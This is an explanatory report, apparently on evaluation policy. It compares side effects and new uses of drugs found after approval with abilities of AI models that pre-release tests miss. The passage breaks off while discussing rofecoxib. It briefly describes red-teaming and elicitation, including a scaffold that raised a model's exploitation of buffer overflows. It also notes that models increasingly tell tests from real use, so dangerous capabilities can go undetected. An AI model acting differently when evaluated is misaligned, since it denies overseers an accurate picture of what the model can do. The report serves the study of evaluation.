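# Drug effects discovered after approval, and what they suggest about undiscovered abilities of AI models

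## How drugs and AI models are tested before release

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it must show in human trials that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. But doctors and researchers have discovered many important effects of medicines only after approval, once far more people were taking them. Some were harms, and others were benefits that gave an old drug a new use. *Mendelian randomization* (Walker, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of statins, which doctors prescribe to lower cholesterol and prevent heart disease. Statins also raise the risk of type 2 diabetes. Researchers first assessed this effect by pooling the results of many statin trials, and British and American regulators now recognise it.

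Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also test their products before release. This report concerns general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text, images and other data and can carry out many kinds of task. A model acquires its abilities in training rather than having engineers write them in one by one, so its developer has to find out afterwards what they are. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) observed that new abilities often surprise developers. A released model might therefore have important abilities that its tests missed, just as approved medicines had effects that their trials missed. How far that comparison holds depends on how the tests work.

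### A drug's path to approval

A company might find that a compound lowers blood sugar in animals and hope to sell it as a treatment for type 2 diabetes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the testing process and describes it in *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. Researchers first use laboratory and animal studies to answer basic questions about safety. The company then submits the results and its plans for human trials to the FDA, whose reviewers have 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold.

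Phase 1 takes several months and involves 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers. Researchers learn how the body handles the drug, how much of it people tolerate and which side effects appear quickly. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients and look for side effects and early evidence of benefit. These studies last from several months to two years, but the groups are too small to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years to determine whether the drug helps a defined population, and it also provides most of the safety data. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass from phase 1 to phase 2, 33% of those go on to phase 3, and 25 to 30% of those get beyond it. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3.

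Every trial follows a protocol that fixes in advance who may take part, at what dose, for how long and which outcomes, called endpoints, the researchers will measure. For the diabetes drug, the main endpoint might be the level of haemoglobin A1c, a blood marker of sugar levels, after 24 weeks. This is a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for outcomes patients care about, such as keeping their sight or avoiding a heart attack, because doctors expect it to predict them. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) examined pivotal trials, the main trials the FDA relies on for its decisions. For drugs that reached the market from 2015 to 2017, the median pivotal trial had 467 patients and lasted 24 weeks. The main endpoint was a surrogate in 59% of the trials and a clinical outcome, such as death or hospitalisation,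 in 23%. A person with diabetes may take a drug for decades, so even a well-run trial of a few hundred people over half a year leaves a great deal unobserved.

Drug trials are strict about guarding against false claims of benefit. The FDA traditionally asked for two successful trials. Prasad and Makary (2026), both of the FDA, calculate in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that an inert substance has a chance of about 250 in 10,000 of looking beneficial by luck in one trial, and about 6 in 10,000 in two (0.025 × 0.025). The same article announced that one trial plus supporting evidence, such as laboratory findings on how the drug works, would become the default. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one was already the most common number of studies behind a new approval from 2017. A second trial with the same endpoints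 mainly protects against a false finding of benefit and does little to reveal an effect that neither trial measures.

Regulators approve a drug for a specific condition, called an indication. The median drug in the sample of Zhang and colleagues had just one. Off-label use means prescribing an approved drug for a condition, patient group or dose that the approval does not cover. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* also includes giving a drug in a different form, such as a solution when the approved form is a capsule. The FDA has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains, and more than half of all use of cancer drugs is off-label. Doctors therefore give approved drugs to kinds of patients, and for diseases, on which nobody tried them beforehand, and can notice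 effects that no trial looked for.

Approval also starts pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of evidence about a drug's effects in general use. Researchers run phase 4 trials on several thousand patients, while doctors and members of the public report suspected drug reactions. A pattern in these reports or in medical records that suggests an unknown effect is called a signal. Walker and colleagues stress that reports cannot establish cause, partly because press coverage inflates their number. Investigators must then test whether the effect is real, using trials, observational studies and basic science.

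### An AI model's path to release

A developer testing whether a trained language model can find and exploit flaws in software has no fixed series of phases to follow. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit to review the evidence, describes AI companies' risk management as largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

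The developer will probably start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and useful for comparing models. Experts then probe the model for weaknesses and dangerous uses, which is called red-teaming. They can adapt their approach to what they see, which a fixed set of tasks does not allow. Their results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

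In a capability evaluation, testers try to establish the most that a model can do in one area, such as cyberattacks. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that lead the model to break a problem into parts. They give it tools such as a command line or internet access, let it make many attempts and keep the best, or have several copies criticise one another. They also build a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Testers with deep access can also train the model further on the kind of task in question, or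 work with a version that has had no safety training, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

Evaluations, like trials, are designed to answer specific questions. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol for assessing the risks of AI systems that act autonomously. METR stated that the protocol would not catch certain other risks, which needed separate evaluations. The target of an evaluation limits what it covers, much as a drug's indication limits what a trial covers.

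### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A model can do a task if at least one feasible way of using it leads to success, so a single success proves the ability. To prove that a model lacks the ability, testers would have to rule out every feasible combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, number of attempts and further training, and they only ever try some of them. A failure therefore shows only that testers did not find the ability with the methods they tried. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

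Their example comes from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several. The 5% therefore reflected both the model and the way it was used. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about one test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for hacking, recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they got them, since an outsider with a better scaffold or more computation may get better results from the same model.

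The asymmetry has limits. A success doesn't prove an ability if the model may have recalled the answers from its training data. Failures also provide some evidence of inability, and a hundred failures by skilled testers who used good tools and trained the model further are better evidence than one failure with a plain prompt. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for human misuse, failures would be reassuring if evaluators could reliably draw more ability out of a model than any attacker could, but they doubt that current evaluators are that good.

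Showing that a drug has an effect is harder than showing that an AI model has an ability. A patient who recovers after taking a pill might have recovered anyway, so researchers need a control group.

### Latent capability, propensity and overhang

A latent capability is something a released AI model can already do, when used in some feasible way, but that nobody has yet shown it doing. This excludes uses beyond anyone's means and skills that a user would first have to teach the model, though the distinction is less clear when a little further training brings out a skill the model nearly had. A capability can stop being latent without any change in the model, as GPT-4 Turbo's skill with buffer overflows did when somebody built the right scaffold.

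Capability is what a model can do when it is well used, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A model may be able to write malicious code and still refuse nearly every request for it. Shevlane and colleagues based their testing scheme on this distinction, with separate evaluations for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them to cause harm. Tests can miss propensities as well as capabilities. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. The finding is worrying, but it concerns a propensity and does not reveal an overlooked ability.

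*Ending the Capability Overhang*, published in January 2026 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines "capability overhang" as the gap between the abilities of AI tools and ordinary people's use of them. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user, measured by the amount of text the models generated while working towards their answers. Of the monthly active users of ChatGPT's business version, 19% had never tried its data analysis. Capability overhang in this sense differs from latent capability because the abilities are already known; OpenAI advertises them, but most people don't use them. The medical counterpart would be an effective drug that doctors prescribe too rarely.

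OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes the company's shock at the creative uses people found for ChatGPT. A use that surprises the developer may reveal a latent capability, or it may only apply a familiar ability to a new purpose, and telling which requires examining the specific case.

### Tests that flatter and tests that miss

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that tests before release do not reliably predict how AI systems perform in real use. Much of their evidence concerns tests that make models look better than they are. Models may have seen benchmark questions in training, or may reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Laboratory tasks also leave out many complications of real work. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real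 project could use it. In another, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. Like a surrogate endpoint, a benchmark score can improve without any improvement in the outcome people want.

Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Results depend heavily on the examples and the prompt, so it is hard to show with confidence that a system cannot do some dangerous task. Performance can rise after release because users let a model compute for longer. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go undetected.

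The evidence in the review dates from before December 2025, and models have improved considerably since, so its figures will be dated. But a single model can still be overrated and underrated at once. A high benchmark score may exaggerate its practical usefulness, which depends on how reliably it serves ordinary users in ordinary work. The same model may fail an evaluation that understates its capability, which depends on the best result anyone can feasibly get from it. Discoveries after release may therefore show that a model is less useful than people thought, as well as that it can do more.

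### The argument from drugs to AI models

The comparison pairs the following things:

| Medicine | AI | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Model | The product under test |
| Effect | Ability | What testers try to find or rule out |
| Patient | Task | A single case in which it may show |
| Trial | Evaluation | A planned set of such cases |
| Prescriber | User | The person who decides how to use the product after release |

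With these pairs in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Drug trials are strict. Companies test in stages, on hundreds or thousands of people, against endpoints that they fix in advance, and most candidate drugs fail.
2. Trials have nevertheless missed important effects, useful ones as well as harmful ones. Prasad and Makary themselves concede that, even when two trials were the default, the FDA approved numerous products that later turned out to have serious safety problems or not to work.
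3. The misses have identifiable reasons. Walker and colleagues name four: trials expose too few people to reveal any but very common or very large effects, they are short, their records may omit effects unrelated to the drug's purpose, and their participants may differ from the patients whom doctors later treat.
4. Tests of AI models have similar limits. Testers try a finite number of tasks with limited time and computation, they score what they thought of scoring, and they use the model differently from many of the people who will use it later.
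5. Tests of AI models may therefore miss abilities for the same reasons, and released models may have latent capabilities. The analogy establishes only that this is possible. Each of the reasons needs evidence from AI models themselves, and the differences between a drug and a model may weaken the inference.

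## How often important drug effects were found only after approval

Several teams have counted how many of the new drugs that the FDA approved over some period later received a serious new warning or left the market. By this measure, roughly a fifth to a third of new drugs turn out to have an important safety problem that the label at approval did not fully describe. Benefits discovered after approval are harder to count because no agency has to announce them, and the available figures measure quite different things.

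### Warnings and withdrawals

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Most were conventional pharmaceuticals, and 39 were biologics, which are medicines, such as antibodies, made with living cells. By February 2017, after a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had had at least one safety event. The study counted 123 events: 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety communications, in which the FDA alerts doctors and the public to a risk, and 3 withdrawals for safety reasons. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

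A boxed warning, often called a black box warning, is a notice that the FDA requires a manufacturer to print in a prominent box on a drug's label. The agency reserves it for special problems, particularly those that may cause death or serious injury. The evidence usually comes from patients, though serious toxicity in animals can be enough. In its coverage of the Downing study, CBS News reported that Humira, a biologic for rheumatoid arthritis, received a boxed warning in 2009 after several patients developed cancer.

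A box is a better sign that a risk was newly recognized than that it is likely, according to an article in The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. The article gives the example of penicillin, which causes a fatal allergic reaction in about one in 100,000 people who take it for the first time. Doctors have long known about this risk, and penicillin has no box. That makes boxes a poor guide to how dangerous a drug is but a fairly good sign that a risk was discovered late. Drugs usually stay in use after they get a box. Only three drugs in the Downing group left the market for safety reasons, and a BMJ blog lists them as valdecoxib (a painkiller), tegaserod (for irritable bowel syndrome) and efalizumab (for psoriasis). In most of the other cases, doctors kept prescribing the drug with more information about its risks.

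*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) is an older study that used a stricter definition and a longer period. It covered the 548 new drugs approved from 1975 through 1999 and drew on 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a compendium of drug labels. It excluded biologics, safety communications and any boxed warning that a drug already had when it first appeared in the book. Forty-five drugs gained a boxed warning and 16 left the market. Five did both, so 56 drugs (10.2%) were affected.

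That percentage underestimates the eventual risk, because little time had passed for problems to emerge in drugs approved in 1998. Lasser and colleagues therefore used the Kaplan-Meier method, which estimates the risk of an event at each drug age from the drugs that researchers could still observe at that age, then combines those risks into a single probability. They estimated a 20% chance that a new drug would gain a boxed warning or be withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, and half of all boxed warnings and withdrawals combined came within seven years.

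The group later extended the work to 748 drugs approved through 2009. According to The Hospitalist, 15.2% of them received at least one boxed warning and 4.3% were withdrawn for safety reasons. Half the warnings appeared only after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, and withdrawals came as late as 30 years. The paper, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), compares drugs approved before and after a 1992 law meant to speed up FDA reviews. The rate of new boxed warnings or withdrawals was 21.2 per 100 drugs before the law and 26.7 after it. Hastier reviews could explain the increase, but so could closer monitoring of the later drugs, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two.

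The typical delay is 4.2 years in one study, seven in another and 12 in a third, partly because Downing and colleagues timed only the first event for each drug. They also followed each drug for at most 16 years, so they would have missed a warning that arrived in year 20. Downing and colleagues' figure of 4.2 years is therefore the typical delay for problems found early enough to be counted, and the delay for all problems must be longer.

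*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large count. It covers the same three kinds of event among 560 drugs approved from 2001 through 2019, followed to the end of 2024. The FDA had taken action on 130 of them, or 23.2%. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that 14.5% of the drugs gained a boxed warning, 13.8% were the subject of a safety communication and 1.4% left the market.

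This is lower than Downing's 32%, presumably in part because the newest drugs had been on sale for only five years and some of their problems have not come out yet. There may also have been a real improvement. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 gave the agency more power to demand studies and label changes after approval. Of the drugs approved before it took effect, 20.7% had a safety action within five years, compared with 14.4% of those approved afterwards, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. The median time to a safety action, among those that came within five years, was 3.1 years before the law and 1.8 years after it.

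The choice of what to count affects the results more than any of this. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, before further studies have confirmed the benefit. After approval, 69.2% of the drugs had some kind of safety action, but additions to the ordinary "warnings and precautions" section of the label accounted for most of that total. Only six drugs (11.5%) gained a boxed warning, and two (3.8%) left the market for safety reasons. The same data could therefore be used to alarm or reassure people about cancer drugs, depending on which figure is cited.

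### Warnings about risks already suspected

Some new warnings concern dangers that were already known before approval. Lasser and colleagues mention alosetron, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome. Reports had linked it to ischaemic colitis, an inflammation of the bowel caused by poor blood supply, before its approval in February 2000. It left the market that November for the same reason. Grepafloxacin, an antibiotic, was approved despite reports of a disturbance in the heart's electrical rhythm and two possible deaths, and it too was later withdrawn. Both dangers had appeared in trials, but the judgement of how serious or common they were changed after approval.

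Counting strengthened warnings as discoveries can greatly inflate the total, as drugs for rare diseases (orphan drugs) show. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs approved in the United States between 1999 and 2018. It found serious safety events after approval for 31 drugs, or 14.5%. Only eight of the 31 received a new boxed warning. The other 23 already had one, which the FDA strengthened. If a discovery must concern a risk that wasn't already in a boxed warning, about three-quarters of these cases don't count. The four cohorts of general or cancer drugs may well include fewer strengthened warnings, but they probably include some. In the Mooghali study, four of the six cancer drugs with a new boxed warning already had a boxed warning when they came onto the market.

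A drug's label may also gain a warning years after the effect was discovered. Beta blockers are heart drugs, and stopping one suddenly can worsen coronary artery disease. Lasser and colleagues found that the label of the beta blocker timolol carried a boxed warning about this from 1983. The same warning was added to metoprolol's label in 1985 and atenolol's in 1987, while three other beta blockers had none. Using atenolol's label to date the discovery would therefore give a date at least four years too late. Some of the long delays in these studies are thus delays in updating labels. The FDA objected at the time that the 2002 analysis overstated the problem, according to a news report, *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

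Still, discounting the figures too far would be a mistake. Learning that a suspected side effect is common enough to kill people is an important discovery, even if somebody had seen a case or two beforehand. The studies that counted only boxed warnings, withdrawals and public alerts also left out many lesser effects. Late discoveries of serious harm therefore seem common, affecting perhaps one new drug in five, but the proportion involving a wholly unsuspected effect is probably smaller, and nobody has measured it well.

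### New uses for approved drugs

DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel (2006) studied who discovers new uses for drugs. They used a drug reference database to identify new uses for 29 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved in 1998. They searched the medical literature from 1999 through 2003, along with patents, for the first report of each use. In five years, the 29 drugs had gained 143 new uses, almost five each on average.

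The researchers sorted the uses by who discovered them. They called a use a "field discovery" if it came out of clinical practice, independently of research at a drug company or university, and a "central discovery" if company or university researchers made or contributed to the discovery. They classified each use by reading the article that first reported it and sending its authors an electronic survey asking whether they had originated the use. By this method, practising clinicians had discovered 82 of the 143 uses, or 57%.

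The classification depends on what the authors disclosed in their articles or in answer to the survey, and a doctor who had discussed the idea with a company scientist might not have mentioned it. The categories also overlap in places, since many practising doctors work in university hospitals. Different rules might change the 57% by a fair amount, but it would have to fall very far before clinicians became a minor source of new uses. Their large share is perhaps unsurprising, since they see many more patients than trial investigators do.

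A larger problem is that a published use may not be effective. If a doctor gives a drug to four patients with another disease and three improve, the report may add a use to the list, even if the patients would have improved anyway. A separate study, published in the same year, covered a wide sample of American prescriptions from 2001 and found that 21% were off-label, as Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006) reported. The study found little or no scientific support for 73% of the off-label cases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2006). These figures are a good reason not to assume that most of the 143 uses are real, but they cover drugs of all ages and kinds, so they can't be used to work out how many are.

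The 2006 count also errs in the other direction, because it could not include uses that never reached print. In a later paper, *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations*, von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong point out that a doctor who finds a valuable new use can help their own patients with it but often has little incentive to tell others. So the 143 uses probably include many that don't work and omit some that do.

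### How much new uses matter

A drug's later uses can also bring in a large share of its sales. Annetine Gelijns and Alan Moskowitz of Columbia University studied the 20 best-selling drugs in the United States in 1993 and found that, by 1995, 40% of the revenue from these drugs came from secondary indications. Nifedipine, for instance, started out as a treatment for angina, the chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, but doctors went on to use it for high blood pressure, migraine and several other conditions. Gelijns and Moskowitz describe their study in the opening chapter of *Capturing the Unexpected Benefits of Medical Research* (Pritchard, 2001), a collection of papers from a London workshop organised partly by the Office of Health Economics, a research body supported by a grant from the British drug industry's trade association.

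The workshop's organisers then checked whether the same was true in Britain. They asked the makers of the 50 leading branded products in the National Health Service (NHS) which indications each product had and when regulators had approved each indication. They received answers for 40 products and compared these with data on why general practitioners were prescribing the products. By value, 62% of prescriptions were for the original indications, 15% were for later ones and 6% were for unlicensed uses. The purpose of the remaining 17% was unclear. Excluding those, later indications and unlicensed uses made up 25% of prescribing.

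Later uses were distributed very unevenly across the 40 products. The reviewers found no prescriptions for later uses of 19 of them. For three products, later uses made up more than 70% of prescribing. A few very versatile drugs therefore account for much of the 25% average, and a new drug's chance of acquiring an important second use is much lower than that figure might suggest.

The gap between the British 25% and the American 40% seems to come mainly from the choice of drugs. For the eight drugs in both studies, new and unlicensed uses accounted for 56% of British sales. Gelijns and Moskowitz had picked blockbusters, and a drug can become a blockbuster because it turns out to treat several diseases. Their 40% shows how valuable later uses can be, but it is not a good estimate for an ordinary drug.

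A later indication is not necessarily a surprise, either. The cardiologist Philip Poole-Wilson raises this problem in his chapter on heart drugs. ACE inhibitors were first sold for high blood pressure. They relax blood vessels, which doctors in the 1970s thought was what a failing heart needed, so testing them in heart failure was an obvious next step. Later, a trial of more than 9,000 people at high risk of heart attacks and strokes found that an ACE inhibitor reduced the death rate from 12.2% to 10.4%. Some doctors concluded that everyone at high risk should take one. But nearly half of the people in the trial had high blood pressure and more than half had already had a heart attack, so most of them already had an established reason to take an ACE inhibitor. Poole-Wilson asks whether this was a new indication or only a new way of describing existing ones.

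His account of beta blockers is a much better example of an unexpected benefit. A Swedish group suggested in 1975 that these drugs helped in heart failure, but their study had no control group and British doctors were sceptical. In the 1980s, a trial gave patients with severe heart failure a full dose of one beta blocker straight away, and more of them died. This seemed to confirm the prevailing view that blocking the nerve signals that stimulate the heart would be harmful, but later trials proved it wrong. In one trial of almost 4,000 patients, the annual death rate was 7.2% on the beta blocker metoprolol and 11.0% on placebo. Poole-Wilson attributes the reversal partly to a better understanding of the disease, but mainly to doctors adjusting the drugs more skilfully to each patient. The NHS review would count a new indication like this the same as a slight rewording of an old one.

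Companies also plan some second uses before a drug goes on sale. While Monsanto was developing Celebrex for arthritis, its researchers searched the literature for other effects of similar drugs and decided to pursue it as a treatment for an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel. If regulators approve such a use a few years after the first, it looks like a late discovery in the sales data, even though the company planned it before launch. By contrast, somebody noticed by chance that the antidepressant bupropion, which was already on the market, reduced the desire to smoke, and regulators approved it as an aid to quitting in 1997.

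### How many discoveries were lucky

Stories like bupropion's have given chance a large place in the history of medicine. In *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012) estimated how many drugs involved serendipity, which they defined as a chance event together with someone able to see what it meant. They found such an event in the history of 84 drugs, or 5.8% of the 1,437 small-molecule drugs on the market (a category that excludes biologics). The event happened in a laboratory for 31 of these drugs and in a clinical setting for 53. Adding 263 drugs with a similar chemical structure and the same medical purpose as one of the 84 brought the total to 347, or 24.1%.

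The widely circulated larger figure counts every drug that owes something to luck, including planned derivatives of chance discoveries, so it doesn't estimate how often discoveries happen by chance. For example, it counts penicillin and its 21 derivatives as 22 drugs, although chemists made the derivatives, such as ampicillin and amoxicillin, on purpose because penicillin worked.

The 5.8% has a different weakness, which is that Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues collected stories from three books and one article rather than investigating the history of each of the 1,437 drugs. One of the books is called *Happy Accidents*, another promises "the human stories" behind well-known medicines, and the article's title begins "Chance favors the prepared mind". People who write such works look for memorable accidents and may make a discovery sound luckier than it was. A drug that none of the four sources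 discussed was counted as owing nothing to chance, whatever its actual history. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that four sources give a limited view, and argue that the true share is probably higher because researchers may prefer to present an accident as the outcome of a plan. That is plausible, but the sources' bias towards good stories would inflate the share, and these data don't show which effect is stronger.

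An accidental discovery counts as late only if it came after approval. The 31 laboratory accidents generally happened before there was a medicine to approve, and some of the 53 clinical discoveries were made during trials. For example, a participant in a trial of dimenhydrinate, which its makers had developed for allergies, noticed that it prevented travel sickness.

Sildenafil and minoxidil, two of the most famous examples of drugs with unexpected effects, are on the same list of 53, but in both cases trials revealed the effect before the FDA first approved the drug. Pfizer first tested sildenafil (Viagra) as a treatment for angina. Men in the early trials reported erections, so the company changed its plans, and the FDA approved the drug for erectile dysfunction in 1998. Minoxidil was a drug for high blood pressure, and investigators saw in trials that it made patients grow unwanted hair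 before the FDA approved the tablets in 1979. Its makers later turned it into a lotion, which the FDA approved for baldness. Both drugs show that trials can reveal effects nobody was looking for.

A more systematic study, *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* (López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues, 2025), found that luck played little part in the discovery of modern antidepressants, starting with the generation that includes fluoxetine (Prozac). It used the original publications to classify each discovery as purely accidental, purely planned, an accident that led to planned work, or planned work that led to an accident. Of 20 drugs, 18 were discovered purely through planned work and none purely by accident.

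The other two were mixed cases. Chemists made moclobemide while looking for drugs to lower blood fats. It failed at that, but tests in rats happened to show that it blocked an enzyme that existing antidepressants also block, so the company developed it as an antidepressant. This chance finding came long before approval. Ketamine began as an anaesthetic, and its effect on depression was discovered in people taking it illicitly. It is the one clear example in the group of an established drug whose real-world use revealed an important benefit.

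Chance may still matter a lot, even though 18 of the 20 drugs were classified as purely planned discoveries. It contributed to most new psychiatric drugs in the 1950s, as the same group had found in earlier work. Rational design has since become more practical, and researchers can now plan successors to drugs that were first found by accident. The classification also covers only a drug's discovery as an antidepressant. Bupropion is among the 18, although its effect on smoking was discovered by accident. A study of how companies find drugs can't show how often doctors and patients later discover other effects of those drugs.

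### Effects that no count includes

None of the figures so far include undiscovered effects, and some evidence suggests there are many. Doernberg and colleagues found that orphan drugs took about eight times as long as other drugs to reach their first safety action, after adjusting for other characteristics. The researchers think this is more likely because problems are harder to detect when few people take a drug than because orphan drugs are safer. If they are right, some orphan drugs with no safety actions are no safer than other drugs, but too few people have taken them for their harmful effects to be detected.

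How closely a drug is studied after approval also seems to affect whether safety problems are found. In the Mooghali study, the FDA had required companies to analyse safety for 13 drugs as part of the follow-up studies meant to confirm their benefit. Of these, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for more data on the drugs that already worried it, which would produce the same pattern. But voluntary reporting certainly misses many adverse drug reactions. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that the FDA's voluntary system receives reports of fewer than 10% of them.

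Some effects will never be found because the drug is no longer sold, which leaves few patients in whom anyone could notice a further harm or an unexpected benefit. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) count 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 of them, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88.

The table shows what each of the main studies counted. The percentages can't be averaged or ranked, because some are shares of drugs, one is a share of new uses and two are shares of money. Nobody has made a similar count for AI models.

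| Study | What it counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | Drugs with a safety withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | 222 drugs approved 2001–2010 | 71 (32%) |
| Lasser and colleagues | Drugs with a safety withdrawal or new boxed warning | 548 drugs approved 1975–1999 | 56 (10.2%); estimated 20% over 25 years |
| Doernberg and colleagues | Same events as Downing and colleagues | 560 drugs approved 2001–2019 | 130 (23.2%) |
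| Mooghali and colleagues | Drugs with any safety action, including ordinary label warnings | 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | 36 (69.2%); new boxed warning for 6 (11.5%) |
| DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel | New uses discovered by practising clinicians | 143 new uses of 29 drugs approved in 1998 | 82 (57%) |
| Gelijns and Moskowitz, in Pritchard | Revenue from secondary indications | US revenue of 20 best-selling drugs | 40% |
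| NHS review, in Pritchard | Prescribing for new or unlicensed uses, by value | Prescribing of 40 leading products with a known purpose | 25% |
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | Drugs with a chance event in their discovery | 1,437 marketed small-molecule drugs | 84 (5.8%); 347 (24.1%) with derivatives |
| López-Muñoz and colleagues | Drugs discovered purely by chance | 20 modern antidepressants | None; 2 partly by chance |

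## Effects too rare or too small to show in the tested sample

Trials miss some effects because too few people take part. If a drug causes a very rare harm, a trial may include nobody who suffers it. If it raises the rate of something common, such as heart attacks, the extra cases will occur in the trial but may be hard to distinguish from chance. A simple calculation gives the chance of missing a rare effect, and it works for test prompts as well as for patients.

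### The chance of seeing no case

Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a proportion p of the people who take it, and that n people take it in a trial. Each of them has a chance of 1 − p of avoiding liver failure. If one person's outcome has no bearing on another's, the chance that all n avoid it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a drug causes liver failure in one person in 5,000 and 1,500 people take it in a trial, the chance that the trial contains no case is 0.9998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 74%. But if a million people take the drug after approval, about 200 of them will have liver failure, and some of those cases will reach the reporting systems.

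The chance of discovering the effect is lower than the remaining 26%, because about 22% of such trials would contain exactly one case and only about 4% would contain two or more. Investigators could easily blame a single liver failure among 1,500 patients on something else.

The same formula shows how much a trial with no cases can rule out. By convention, researchers treat a rate as implausible if it would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate is therefore the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and:

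p ≈ 3/n

If no case occurs among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 1,500 people, that is one in 500, ten times the rate in the example. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an effect that occurs in one person in 5,000, researchers would need to give the drug to 15,000 people. The median pivotal trial in the sample of Zhang and colleagues had 467 patients. Even if all of them had taken the drug and none had shown the effect, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 156.

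### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

A case of liver failure in a healthy volunteer would attract attention because it so rarely happens without a cause. But many older people have heart attacks whatever medicine they take, so investigators can only compare the number in the group on the drug with the number in another group. Both numbers vary by chance, and a count of independent events typically varies by roughly its square root.

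In one trial of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, the rate of heart attacks and similar events was 1.50 per 100 patients per year on the drug and 0.78 on placebo. At those rates, a six-month trial with 1,000 patients in each group would average about 4 events in the placebo group and 7 or 8 in the drug group. The expected difference is less than 4, and the typical chance variation in that difference is √(3.9 + 7.5), or about 3.4. A drug that nearly doubles the risk could therefore easily look harmless in a trial of this size.

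The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib in May 1999. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2, so doctors hoped it would relieve pain with less damage to the stomach. The safety data at approval covered about 5,000 people who had taken it and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

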